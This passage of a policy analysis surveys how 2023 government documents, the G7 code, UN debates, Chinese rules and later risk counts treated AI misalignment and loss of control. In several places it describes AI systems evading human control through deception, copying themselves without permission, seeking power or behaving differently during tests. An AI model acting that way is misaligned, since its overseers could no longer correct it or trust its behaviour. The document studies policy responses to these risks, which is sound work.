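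All three examples concern what a model can do. A model still meets the definition if safeguards block the dangerous ability, so a company could not avoid it by training the model to refuse dangerous requests. Shevlane and colleagues had recommended the same caution in May, proposing that developers assume a capable model will be misused or misaligned. They had also wanted tests of what a model tends to do, which the definition does not cover. A model with a great talent for deception would qualify whether or not it tended to deceive.

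### Which duties followed

Biden gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require companies to report on these models. The companies had to describe their training plans, who held the finished model, how they protected it from theft, and how it performed in *red-teaming* (testing by people who try to find a system's flaws). These requirements covered all three kinds of danger.

Officials needed a simple test for which companies had to report, so they used size until the department wrote something better. A company had to report a model if training it took more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report them. A cluster at that threshold would need about eleven and a half days to perform 10²⁶ operations, and longer in practice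 because no cluster runs at its maximum all the time.

The order's computing limit for biological models was a thousand times lower than its general limit, which shows how seriously officials took biological risk. But these models fit the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model badly, because a model trained only on DNA has not learned from broad data and may have far fewer than tens of billions of parameters. The order set no equivalent lower limit for models that were unusually good at deception, and nobody in 2023 knew how to set one.

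The executive order covered weapons in the most detail. The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to assess how AI might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and to recommend rules. The Pentagon had to commission a study of biological risks from the National Academies, which advise the government on science. The Energy Department had to build tools for testing whether models produce nuclear, chemical or biological threats. Agencies also had to check whether the data they published could help someone make such weapons.

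The most practical measure concerned companies that sell made-to-order DNA. The White House science office had to write standards for screening sequences and customers. Sellers could ignore the standards, but laboratories with federal life-sciences funding could then no longer buy from them. Homeland Security was to test whether the screening worked. Screening might also obstruct a misaligned system, since Yudkowsky had warned in March that an AI could order biological material by email. But the drafters justified it as a guard against human misuse, and Yudkowsky is unlikely to have expected it to stop a superintelligence.

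The order set different duties for *cyberattacks*. The Commerce Department had to propose rules under which American cloud companies would report foreigners who rented their computers to train very large models. Foreign resellers would have to verify their customers' identities. Regulators had to assess every year how AI might make power grids and other essential systems easier to attack, and the Treasury had to advise banks. The Pentagon and Homeland Security also each had to try using AI defensively, to find flaws in government software.

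*Evasion of human control* has no subsection among the safety measures. The rules on reporting tests come closest to setting a specific duty. Until NIST wrote guidance on red-teaming, companies did not have to run any tests, but they had to submit any results they had on four subjects: biological weapons, software flaws, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

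Self-replication is only a rough substitute for evasion, because a computer worm can copy itself without deceiving anyone, and a model could mislead its overseers for years without making a copy. Biden's officials probably took the self-replication item from the July voluntary commitments, which contain nearly the same tests. The officials left out one of those tests, for bias, and dealt with discrimination in a separate part of the order.

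NIST could have included deception in its guidance on red-teaming, because the order's definition of red-teaming covers "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors". But when Biden told NIST to develop ways of evaluating dangerous capabilities, he gave only cybersecurity and biosecurity as examples. Homeland Security and the Energy Department already had weapons experts, but no department had long experience with deceptive software. An official who wanted to work on deception would have had to argue that it was part of someone's job.

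The government said the reporting rules started on time. In January 2024 the Commerce Department announced that it was using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to obtain safety results from companies. By that summer the department had still not disclosed which companies had to comply, according to a tracker kept by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). Outsiders therefore could not tell whether any company had reported a test for self-replication. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

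### Workers, civil rights, privacy and competition

Most of the order dealt with matters other than safety and security. Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* (2023) counted 150 separate requirements, of which 23, or 15%, covered safety standards, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, and CBRN weapons. Another 21 were about hiring AI experts into the government. Equity and civil rights was also among the largest subjects. The paper warned that such counts can mislead, since one requirement may be a short memo and another a new set of regulations.

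The civil rights measures covered specific decisions about people. The attorney general had to report on AI in sentencing, parole, policing and prisons. The Department of Labor had to explain to federal contractors how to avoid discrimination when using AI to hire. Housing officials had to explain how landlords could break the law by using tenant-screening software, for instance if it relied on eviction records. Agencies that run welfare programmes had to address unjust refusals and people's right to appeal to a human. Unlike the risk of AI evading human control, each of these problems had an official responsible for it and usually an existing law that applied.

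Biden ordered two reports on workers, one on AI's effects on the labour market and another on how the government could support people who lose their jobs to it. The Department of Labor also had to write advice for employers and remind them to pay staff for all the hours they work under AI monitoring. These measures were a clear advance on the British white paper, but none of them would have stopped an employer from replacing its staff with AI.

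The privacy measures mainly covered the government's own conduct. Agencies had to identify the personal data they bought from brokers, and NIST had to advise them on statistical methods that reveal facts about a group without exposing its members. The measures on competition were weaker. Biden accepted part of the AI Now Institute's argument, that dominant companies could use their chips, computing power and data to hold back rivals. But he could only encourage the Federal Trade Commission, an independent regulator, to consider using its powers. The order gave more definite instructions on helping small businesses, including up to $2 million in prize money for programmes that support start-ups.

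Deadlines are another measure of priority, and by that measure the order, though broad, treated national security as most urgent. Stanford HAI found that 90% of the requirements on safety had deadlines, compared with 64% of those on civil rights and 50% of those on workers and on privacy. The institute's earlier research had found that agencies were considerably more likely to complete tasks with deadlines, or at least to do so in a way that outsiders could confirm. Some of the gap reflects the type of work, since enforcing civil rights law is ongoing, while a report on bioweapons can be finished.

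### A forum on doomsday and a profile without it

On 6 December the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, held a closed forum on "risk, alignment, and guarding against doomsday scenarios", one of nine such meetings that autumn. The guests included Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky had co-founded; Martin Casado of a16z, Andreessen's firm; and Janet Haven of Data & Society, which studies the social effects of technology. No American institution had given misalignment so prominent a place, but the guests did not have to agree on a list of risks or on any measure.

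NIST's next list was far more detailed. Biden's order had called for a companion to the January 2023 framework that would cover generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content. NIST published it in July 2024. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), subtitled *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*, covers 12 risks that are, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2024), either unique to generative AI or made worse by it. AgentCertified, a website about certifying AI agents, lists their names, which are explained here in brief:

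1. *CBRN information or capabilities*: help with weapons.
2. *Confabulation*: false statements that a model presents with confidence.
3. *Dangerous, violent or hateful content*: for example, encouragement of self-harm.
4. *Data privacy*: leaks of personal information.
5. *Environmental impacts*: chiefly the energy that models use.
6. *Harmful bias and homogenisation*: discrimination, and outputs that become too much alike.
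7. *Human-AI configuration*: poor arrangements between people and systems, such as excessive trust.
8. *Information integrity*: misinformation and deliberate deception of the public.
9. *Information security*: cyberattacks that AI assists, and attacks on AI itself.
10. *Intellectual property*: copying of protected work.
11. *Obscene, degrading or abusive content*: including sexual images of real people.
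12. *Value chain and component integration*: faults in data or software that a developer gets from someone else.

The list is alphabetical, so the position of weapons at the top does not indicate their importance. Of the executive order's three examples, weapons have their own heading and cyberattacks fall under information security, but evasion of human control has no heading.

The heading closest to loss of control is human-AI configuration. It includes people who rely too much on a system or grow emotionally attached to it. This overlaps with the gradual route to loss of control that the British government described, in which people hand over more and more decisions. The heading does not obviously cover a system that acts to reduce human control. A company could therefore work through all 12 headings and find that its staff did not trust its AI sales agent too much, without ever asking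 whether the agent behaved differently during tests.

NIST suggested more than 200 voluntary actions for addressing the 12 risks. It organised them by the functions of the older framework, so companies that use both documents still have the older framework's advice to deactivate systems that don't behave as intended. Deactivation is a measure against misalignment in general, but a company has to know about the misbehaviour before it can act.

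The table puts the four questions to each document and meeting.

| Document or meeting | Misalignment or loss of control | Place | Mechanism | Measure against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework, January 2023 | In plain words, as departure from intended use | Under safety | – | Monitoring and shutdown |
| Senate hearing, May | Self-copying and escape | One of Altman's examples | – | Licences and tests |
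| Senate hearing, July | Named | One of Bengio's four factors; last in Amodei's order | In outline | Off-switch, limits on access |
| White House commitments, July | Self-copying | One item on a list of tests | – | Voluntary testing |
| Executive order, October | Evasion of human control | Last of three examples | Only the means, deception or obfuscation | Reporting of existing test results |
| Senate forum, December | Named in the title | Main subject | – | – |
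| NIST profile, July 2024 | Excessive trust at most | Part of one heading in 12 | – | Deactivation, from the older framework |

Neither NIST nor the White House explained why an AI system would try to evade control, though the British government had published its account of two routes to loss of control four days before Biden signed the order. Without an explanation, testers working from the order's wording would have to guess what to look for. If they know that many goals are easier to achieve without human interference, they can design a test in which a model could achieve its goal more easily by deceiving its supervisors.

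NIST is now revising the 2023 framework. According to NIST's website, the White House instructed the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Loss of control was not among these subjects, and the framework never had a heading for it.

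## The G7, the United Nations and China

On the day President Biden signed his executive order, the G7 published a code of conduct for AI developers. Its list of risks begins with weapons, as the order's does. Less than eight weeks earlier, G7 ministers had named disinformation, copyright and privacy among their main concerns and had not mentioned weapons at all. The United Nations and China also named some dangers that year that had little place in British or American lists, such as foreign interference in a country's politics or having no access to AI.

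### What G7 governments named first

In May 2023 the G7's leaders met in Hiroshima and started a series of talks on generative AI called the Hiroshima AI Process. Japan, which chaired the group that year, sent members a questionnaire in June. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, analysed the answers. The G7 consists of the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain, France, Italy and Canada, and the European Union also takes part, so the survey had very few respondents, all of them public authorities.

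In *AI に関する国際的なルールメイキングと生成 AI のインパクト*, a Japanese review of international rule-making, 上河辺 (2023) reports that every respondent named disinformation and the manipulation of opinion as a risk, and that most also named violations of intellectual property and threats to privacy. In testimony on openparliament.ca, Canada's privacy commissioner listed, in order, disinformation, copyright, privacy, and bias and discrimination. In a statement on 7 September, the G7's digital ministers (2023) took six examples of key concerns from the OECD's report: transparency, disinformation, intellectual property, privacy, fairness, and "security and safety". Safety came last, though the ministers did not say they were ranking the concerns. None of these accounts mentions loss of control.

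The survey is weak evidence that governments were unconcerned about AI escaping human control. In May, the leaders had already suggested topics for the talks, including intellectual property, transparency and disinformation, and the ministers named the same three first in September. Officials answering the survey had good reason to mention subjects that were already on the agenda. The questions were also about generative AI, and it is easier to imagine a video generator producing a fake speech than escaping human control. The OECD's *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes the results as a snapshot of the first half of 2023.

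Britain, a G7 member, had by October made loss of control one of its two priorities for the Bletchley summit. The OECD's later work also suggests that the question matters. Its November 2024 report on possible *future* risks included unexpected harms from misalignment, according to DataGuidance.

### Seven risks in the Hiroshima code

The ministers' September statement included a draft of ten principles for developers. The first asked them to take "appropriate safety measures" before releasing a system, without specifying what those measures should guard against. The final version was far more specific. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* asks companies to test for seven kinds of risk:

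1. help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
2. help with cyberattacks;
3. dangers to health and safety, for example if a system can control physical equipment or interfere with power and water supplies;
4. models that copy themselves or train other models;
5. risks to society and individuals, such as discrimination and breaches of privacy law;
6. threats to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation;
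7. an event that sets off a chain reaction and harms up to "an entire city", a whole field of activity or a whole community.

The first five items follow, in the same order, the tests that seven American companies promised the White House in July. *Generative AI* (Malgieri and Kamath, 2023) says that the code developed from drafts by the EU and the United States, so the clause on self-copying very probably came from the American side. The G7 added nuclear weapons, the training of other models, and the last two items.

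The fourth item in the code comes closest to describing loss of control, but it does so poorly. Engineers often use one model to help train another, and they copy models whenever they need to serve more customers. Shevlane and colleagues had worried about a model that spreads copies of itself without permission. The G7 left out that condition and did not explain why a model might copy itself or what harm would follow. A tester could therefore find that a model can copy itself and still not know whether the result was alarming.

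The code also asks companies to share information about "attempts by AI actors to circumvent safeguards". This refers to misuse, because the OECD uses "AI actors" to mean the people and organisations that build, run or use AI. The phrase is easy to misread as a warning about deceptive machines.

ACS, the Australian computing society, read the code's items on self-replication and weapons as a "tacit endorsement" of the view that AI may threaten humanity's existence. That reading goes too far, because neither danger has to threaten humanity's survival, and the largest disaster whose size the code specifies is one that affects a city.

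Disinformation fell to sixth place and copyright dropped off the list of risks, but the G7 dealt with both elsewhere in the code, and more concretely than with self-replication. It asked companies to develop watermarks or similar techniques to help people recognise AI-generated material, and to introduce safeguards for copyrighted work. For self-replication, it asked companies to "devote attention" to the risk in their testing and to adopt measures against it, as for every risk on the list, but it did not suggest what those measures might be. It wanted companies to prioritise research on democratic values, human rights, children, privacy, bias and false information. Alignment was not among those priorities, although the code separately encouraged research on safety and on making models interpretable.

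The ministers returned to disinformation in December. According to Japan's communications ministry (2023), in *広島ＡＩプロセスについて*, they agreed on a twelfth principle, for everyone who develops or uses advanced AI, which calls for better public understanding of risks such as disinformation. They also supported trials of technology to counter disinformation. Asia News Network's *G7 agrees on AI-related guidelines at ministerial meeting* (2023) attributes the agreement to a shared sense of urgency about false information, with elections due in Taiwan, the European Union and the United States the following year. Disinformation was still the G7's main concern, judging by the measures it took and not by the order of its list.

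The code mentions workers only among the people who should receive education and training in digital skills, and does not mention job loss. It condemns discrimination in general terms, but *The Gender Code* (2025) points out that neither the code nor the accompanying principles mention gender.

The code is voluntary. The OECD's *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* (2024) asks companies how they identify the listed risks and how they define an "unreasonable" one. A company that counted few risks as unreasonable could release a risky model and still fill in the form truthfully.

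### The United Nations

The UN Security Council held its first public debate on AI on 18 July, with Britain in the chair. The secretary-general, António Guterres, spoke of terrorists and criminals using AI, of systems that malfunction, and of AI combined with nuclear weapons and biotechnology. He also said that some of the technology's creators had warned of existential risks. He wanted a treaty by 2026 to ban weapons that choose and attack targets without human control.

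Two outside experts also spoke. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that a system able to help scientists understand biology might also help someone make a biological weapon, and that governments needed reliable ways to test such systems. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, saw a danger in the systems themselves, saying that people had not given a future superintelligence any practical reason to protect humans. Like Yudkowsky's argument, Zeng's does not require a machine that hates people. It also has the same gap, because Zeng did not show that a system would need such a reason to behave well.

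China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, said people must always be able to press a stop button at critical moments. Russia's representative doubted that the Security Council was the right place for the discussion and preferred to leave it to specialised bodies. The Council did not adopt a list of risks or any measures.

The phrase "human control" had two meanings in that debate. In talks about weapons, it means a person decides whether to fire. A drone that selects its own targets may lack this kind of control and still do what its commander wants, and the commander may be able to recall it at any time. Loss of control in the British government's sense means nobody can recall the system. A ban on autonomous weapons would directly address the first problem but do little about a misaligned system in a company's data centre.

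Two days after the debate, Guterres published *A New Agenda for Peace*, a policy brief that covered AI. It urged states to write national strategies for responsible AI and to negotiate rules for its military use. It also raised the idea of a new global institution. In October he set up an advisory body of 39 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. The body published its interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in December.

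The advisory body did not adopt a definitive list of risks. It considered sorting them by who or what is vulnerable, from individuals through society and the economy to the environment. NIST had also sorted harms by who suffers them, but mainly to help an organisation manage its own systems. The UN experts were thinking of whole populations and countries, which makes different problems visible. Suppose a ministry of health adopts a diagnostic program that works well in the capital but badly for patients who speak a minority language. This case falls outside the British summit's two categories, because nobody has misused the program and officials can switch it off at any time. Someone starting from a list of vulnerable groups would find the problem quickly.

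The scheme is less helpful for loss of control, which describes how a disaster happens and could affect individuals, economies and the environment at once. An official using the scheme might list the risk under every heading without assigning anyone to prevent it.

The advisory body also discussed "missed uses", meaning benefits that people forgo because they are too cautious. In its example, AI tutors raise worries about pupils' privacy and teachers' independence, but hundreds of millions of children have no good schooling, so refusing the technology also has a downside. The British government had similarly warned that a loss of public trust could deny future generations the benefits of AI. But almost any rule prevents some beneficial use, so a company could cite "missed uses" against any safety test that delayed its product. The idea is useful only if somebody estimates both the benefit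 and the harm.

Unequal access was a closely related concern. A few companies in a few countries have most of the computing power, data and expertise needed to build advanced AI. The UN experts thought other countries might therefore bear the harms without sharing the gains or having a say in the rules. British MPs had also listed access to data and computing power among their twelve challenges, but their main concern was that a few large firms had most of both. In October, the G7 leaders (2023) said they hoped their work on AI would help close "digital divides".

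### Two Chinese documents

China's internet regulator and six other agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* in July. The binding measures took effect on 15 August, while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act. Malgieri and Kamath describe China's approach as "prescriptive, state-led", in contrast to the voluntary approaches of the G7, the United States and Japan.

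China's interim measures on generative AI require companies that offer it to the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values". Their services must not produce material that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, damages the country's image, encourages separatism or undermines social stability. The ban also covers terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, pornography and harmful false information. The April draft had required generated content to be true and accurate, which no developer of language models could have guaranteed. Under the final text, companies must take effective measures to improve accuracy.

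Many of the other requirements would have been familiar to British and American policymakers. Companies must prevent discrimination, respect intellectual property and privacy, label generated images and video, and keep children from becoming dependent on their services. The section on discrimination names gender, along with ethnicity, belief, age, health and other traits, which makes it more specific on this point than the Hiroshima code.

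The measures don't mention loss of control. They also exempt research and development that a company doesn't offer to the public, so a laboratory could train and test a dangerous model without falling under them. They do come close to imposing a legal duty to correct a model's behaviour. A company that finds its service has produced illegal content must stop the output, retrain the model or take similar steps, and report the matter. Services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment and must register their algorithms with the state.

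If a chatbot accurately describes the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, its makers may well have intended that answer, but a Chinese regulator would regard it as a fault to remove. Andreessen had argued that aligning AI with human values always means aligning it with the values of particular people, and in China the law specifies whose. The technical problem is similar whichever values a government chooses, because developers in every country struggle to make a model follow any rule reliably.

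China's second document, the *Global AI Governance Initiative*, is a short statement of principles for other governments. China published it in October at a forum on the Belt and Road, its overseas infrastructure programme. It is broader than the domestic measures and closer to the language of Bletchley. It calls for tests based on levels of risk, systems whose behaviour people can explain and predict, and AI that always remains under human control. It also warns against misuse by terrorists and organised criminals, and calls for states to be cautious about military AI.

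The initiative's main addition is sovereignty. It asks companies to obey local law when they sell AI abroad, and opposes using AI to manipulate opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in another country's internal affairs. It also holds that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, and objects to exclusive groups and technological barriers that hold some of them back. That objection was almost certainly aimed at American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which Washington tightened that same week. Beijing saw the restrictions themselves as a danger in the development of AI. American officials justified them as protection against China's military use of AI.

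### The same words for different fears

Disinformation, discrimination and privacy appear in the G7's code, the UN's discussions and both countries' domestic policies, but the G7 and China mean partly different things by disinformation. G7 ministers feared that false stories would damage elections, and worried particularly about manipulation from abroad. China's initiative also condemns foreign manipulation, but the country's domestic measures forbid some content because of its political effect, whether or not it is true. A watermark that identifies a fake video would serve both aims, but an independent newspaper that exposes official lies would serve only the aim of countering false stories.

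Human control is a similar case. China endorsed it in October and two weeks later signed the Bletchley Declaration, which refers to "issues of control". Rival governments could therefore agree to name the risk, which was not obvious in advance. But neither the Chinese initiative nor the Hiroshima code explains how people would lose control or sets a test result that would oblige a developer to stop. Zeng had offered the Security Council an explanation in July, but none of the later G7 or Chinese texts used it.

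Malgieri and Kamath described a divide in the 2023 debate between people in the technology industry who spoke of existential risk, and scholars and activists who emphasised immediate threats to democracy and human rights. Unequal access to AI was an immediate problem too, but it fits neither side well. Western campaigners against biased software wanted to protect people from systems already in use around them. Many governments without large AI industries also wanted more AI, on better terms, which slower development alone would not have given them.

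## How often each kind of risk was mentioned

No published count of AI risks appears to cover only 2023 or only opinion articles. Five larger counts include texts from that year. In one, about 7% of news articles on AI's harms mentioned existential risks, a category that includes misalignment and loss of control. In another, nearly half of research frameworks covered AI systems that pursue their own goals. Both figures can be right, because the researchers counted different texts in different ways.

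### News articles

For the first of two large counts of news coverage, three researchers at Northwestern University and the University of Amsterdam gathered 16,312 English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024 that reported negative effects of AI. Economic risks came up in 25.3% of them, deception and manipulation in 18.5%, and existential risks in 7.24%, or about 1,180 articles. The existential category covers more than misalignment, so the share for misalignment alone was presumably lower. Software classified the articles with only modest accuracy, so the percentages are less precise than their decimals suggest.

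The second count comes from *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), which used the seven risk domains of the AI Risk Repository, so journalists can be compared with researchers. The team searched a global news database for 40 terms, such as "chatbot" and "facial recognition", and downloaded 31,252 articles from outlets in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to pick out the articles that described an effect of AI on people or society, summarise each negative effect in a sentence, and assign each sentence to one domain. This produced 36,793 negative effects from 12,385 articles, or about three per article.

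The researchers checked each step against their own reading. They measured two of the steps with an F1 score, which is 1 at best and falls when a model puts items in a category where they don't belong or misses items that do. GPT-4o scored 0.82 at picking out relevant articles and 0.90 at assigning domains, each on a sample of 300. It scored 1 for the domain that contains misalignment, but that score rests on only a fraction of the 300 test items, which were spread over seven domains. Its summaries were sound for 48 of 50 articles. These are good results, but errors at one step carry over into the next.

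In the American articles, socioeconomic and environmental harms came first, at 37.4%, followed by misuse at 31.1%. British outlets put misuse slightly ahead of socioeconomic harms, and South African outlets gave socioeconomic harms the largest share of any country, 44.7%. "AI system safety, failures and limitations", the domain that contains misalignment, had 20.1% in the American articles and was not among the top two in any country.

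That 20.1% is almost certainly much too high an estimate of misalignment, because the domain also covers unreliable systems and systems that nobody can interpret. Allaham and colleagues found that left- and right-leaning American outlets wrote about different parts of the domain. Left-leaning outlets reported that chatbots had crude safeguards that users could easily break, while right-leaning outlets were more concerned with extinction and the loss of control over civilisation.

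The domain for discrimination and toxic content combines complaints that differ even more. It appeared in 36.1% of articles from right-leaning American outlets and 24.9% of those from left-leaning ones. Many of the right-leaning articles complained that chatbots were biased against conservatives, while left-leaning ones described mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour, so the higher figure doesn't show that the right cared more about racial bias.

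The researchers could download only 17.5% of the articles they had located, partly because many were behind paywalls. Forbes supplied more than a tenth of the American articles, and the Jerusalem Post supplied 71% of the Israeli ones. The published shares cover 2022 to 2024 as a whole and combine opinion articles with news reports.

Other studies of AI news are less useful here because most describe the general tone or subject of coverage. Allaham and colleagues cite a 2018 study of British media in which right-leaning outlets emphasised economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning ones emphasised discrimination and privacy. Roe and Perkins examined British headlines about ChatGPT and AI in 2023 and found no strong polarisation. Ryazanov and colleagues' study is the closest in date, covering articles up to the end of May 2023, but many sentences about danger in those articles were too vague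 to assign to any one kind of risk.

### Research frameworks

The AI Risk Repository counts how many frameworks, or documents that classify AI risks, mention each kind of risk. Slattery and colleagues divided its seven domains into 23 subdomains, so misalignment has its own count. The first edition, from 2024, drew on 43 frameworks and is the closest to the 2023 debate. A later edition drew on 65.

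| Subdomain | Share of frameworks, first edition (43) | Share of frameworks, later edition (65) |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% | 63% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 54% | 57% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 46% | 48% |
| Inequality and job quality | 34% | 41% |

Researchers covered misalignment less often than discrimination or weapons, but more often than harm to workers. Coverage of job quality and inequality grew most between the editions. If the team kept all the original frameworks, more than half of the 22 new ones must have covered that subject, compared with about a third of the first 43. Roughly half of the new ones covered misalignment, so interest in it hardly changed.

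The 2026 edition has 74 frameworks, only nine more than before. If it kept the earlier frameworks and their coding, the share that covers misalignment can't have changed much and must be between 42% and 54%.

The repository also counts individual risks, 777 in its first edition, and by that measure the order changes. Misalignment accounts for 8% of them, the same as discrimination, while cyberattacks and weapons account for 5%. Frameworks that covered misalignment contained about three entries on it each, and those that covered weapons contained fewer than two, probably because researchers who took misalignment seriously split it into several mechanisms, as Hendrycks and colleagues did with proxy gaming, goal drift, power-seeking and deception. A writer could therefore present either weapons or misalignment as researchers' greater concern by choosing whether to quote the share of frameworks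 or the share of risks.

Loss of control is harder to count because the repository splits it between two categories. A system that seeks power for itself falls under misalignment, while people gradually handing over decisions to machines falls under loss of human agency, a subdomain of human-computer interaction. In the first edition, 27% of frameworks covered loss of human agency. Some of them also covered misalignment, so the two shares can't be added, but between 46% and 73% of frameworks covered at least one of the two.

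Frameworks mentioned structural risk less often. Only 12% covered competition between developers or states, even though Hendrycks and colleagues, Critch and Russell, and the pause letter had all treated it as a major cause of disaster. Slattery and colleagues recorded each risk as its source presented it, without adding causes of their own, so a framework that warned of unsafe systems but didn't mention the race to release them would count towards safety but not competition.

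These shares come from frameworks that classify AI risks, and mostly exclude open letters and opinion articles. The people classifying the risks had usually thought about the subject for longer than a columnist or a member of parliament. Even so, the average framework in the first edition covered only seven of the 23 subdomains, and the most thorough covered 16.

### Company rules and government documents

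*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* extracts 314 specific risks from eight government policies and 16 company policies, and groups them into 45 broader categories, then 16, then four. Researchers read the policies line by line and chose not to use language models, which might have invented categories. Every set of company policies covered harassment and privacy violations, and all but one covered child sexual abuse.

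Misalignment could hardly have been mentioned often, because the company documents were acceptable-use policies, which bind only customers. Such a policy can forbid a shop to use an AI sales agent for fraud, but it cannot sensibly forbid the agent to learn to lie when the shop never wanted it to. In that case the shop has done nothing wrong, and the agent is not a party to the contract.

The category closest to loss of control is the unsafe operation of autonomous systems, which only six of the 13 sets of policies covered. It belongs to a group called "operational misuses" and concerns customers who let a model run something dangerous without a person in charge. That could lead to a loss of control, but the policies treat it as the customer's mistake.

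No company policy covered the disempowerment of workers, although Biden's executive order did. The reason may be similar, since a company that sells software to automate office work has little incentive to forbid that use.

The 314 categories are also a misleading measure of how much attention each subject received. Privacy accounts for 72 and discrimination for 60, together 42% of the total. The researchers got these numbers by multiplication. They combined every kind of discriminatory activity with each of 20 protected traits, such as race, age and pregnancy. They did nothing similar for autonomous systems. If they had combined each kind of unsafe operation with 20 places where it might happen, such as hospitals and power stations, that subject would have looked much larger even though the policies were the same.

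The fifth count covers many more documents. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, keeps an archive called AGORA of laws, standards and other documents about AI. In a pilot study, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2025), Mylius, Slattery and colleagues sorted more than 950 of these documents by the repository's subdomains. They first compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, according to CSET, and chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to read the rest. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) announced an April 2026 update that extended the work to more than 1,000 documents.

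In the updated ranking from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the five subdomains that the most documents covered were:

1. attacks on AI systems and weaknesses in their security;
2. failures of governance;
3. systems that are unreliable or not capable enough;
4. breaches of privacy;
5. systems that nobody can interpret.

The five least-mentioned risks were the welfare of AI systems, risks from several AI systems interacting, the devaluation of human work and culture, the concentration of power, and environmental harm. Misalignment is in neither the top five nor the bottom five, so it ranks between sixth and nineteenth out of 24. The repository has gained one subdomain since its first edition.

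Governance failure's second-place ranking may be too high. Under the scoring rules, a document that sets up a committee doesn't count as covering governance failure unless it also describes how such arrangements might fail. But the MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the model tended to mark a risk as covered wherever a document used governance language, which is common in laws and official guidance. A full check of the model's reliability was still under way when the team published its results, which use the archive as of 23 March 2026.

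Most documents in the AGORA archive are American federal documents, many of them bills that never became law. The archive also leaves out general laws that apply to AI without mentioning it. For example, a ban on racial discrimination in lending applies to a bank's software, but AGORA would not normally include it. Loss of control has no comparable older law, so any rule on it would most likely appear in a new document about AI. The archive may therefore understate how much American law does about discrimination and jobs compared with misalignment.

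### Why the shares differ

The news study and the repository use the same seven domains, so their results can be compared. The figures for frameworks come from the repository's first edition.

| Domain | Frameworks | American news | British news |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 76% | 20.1% | 18.9% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 73% | 37.4% | 36.8% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 71% | 20.2% | 21.2% |
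| Malicious actors and misuse | 68% | 31.1% | 38.0% |
| Privacy and security | 68% | 14.4% | 15.4% |
| Misinformation | 44% | 19.5% | 18.4% |
| Human-computer interaction | 41% | 9.2% | 10.9% |

Every figure is much higher for the frameworks than for the news, but this doesn't mean that journalists ignored risk. A framework is meant to be a complete list, while a news article usually describes one event and, in this sample, about three harms. The order of the domains is therefore more informative than the size of the figures. Safety ranked first in the frameworks and fourth in both countries' news, while misuse ranked joint fourth in the frameworks and first or second in the news.

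How common a risk appears depends as much on the denominator as on the choice of texts. Across all six countries, 2,366 articles reported a harm in the safety domain, which is 19% of the articles that described any harm but less than 8% of all the AI articles the researchers downloaded. The first figure is better for judging what people feared about AI, and the second for estimating how often a newspaper reader would have come across the subject.

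Broad categories also get more mentions than narrow ones. Economic risks reached 25.3% in the first news study. In the second, the American share for socioeconomic and environmental harms was 37.4%, partly because that domain also includes pollution, concentrated power and weak regulation. In the AGORA ranking, governance failure is near the top, but three of the five lowest subdomains belong to the same domain. A reader who saw only a single figure for the domain might conclude that officials paid steady attention to economic harm, when they wrote a great deal about regulation and little about the value of human work.

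*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) distinguished between mentioning a risk and setting out measures to address it. It scored 684 American federal documents from the AGORA archive, dated between January 2020 and January 2026. A document scored one if it did not mention a risk, two if it gave the risk a few sentences at most, and three if it set out explicit measures, usually in a paragraph or more. For nearly every risk subdomain, fewer than half of the documents that mentioned it scored three.

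A count of mentions would record Biden's executive order as covering both weapons and the evasion of human control, although it gives weapons more attention. Under these scoring rules, the order would probably get a three for weapons, because it told several departments what to study, test and regulate. It would probably get no more than a two for the evasion of human control, which appears in a phrase in a definition and is among the risks covered by some reporting rules.

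*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* found a similar gap in Europe. The EU's data protection law and AI Act, including the passages that explain their aims, mention risks in 23 of the study's 45 categories. The AI Act sets mandatory requirements for only seven of them.

A high score does not guarantee good policy either. Hung and colleagues point out that they measured how much attention documents gave each risk, and that a risk with little coverage may be well regulated elsewhere. For example, a panel of 272 experts rated finance and health care as highly vulnerable to AI risks, yet both received less coverage than national security. Banks and hospitals already must follow many rules that were written without AI in mind.

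### The four questions put to 25 texts

The table shows whether each of 25 lists, letters and articles from 2023 explains how misalignment or loss of control would come about, which none of the five counts covers. It also answers the other three questions for each text. "Partly" covers indirect references (such as to self-copying models), explanations that leave out a main step, and measures that are general or shared with other risks.

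Sixteen of the 25 texts name misalignment or loss of control outright, and nine give it its own category, but only four explain how it would happen. The gap is widest among the 11 official texts, where eight name the risk and only one, the British discussion paper, explains it. Six of the 25 attach a specific measure to the risk. The sample consists of prominent texts, several of which became prominent because of what they said about catastrophe, so sixteen in 25 is not an estimate of how common the subject was in 2023.

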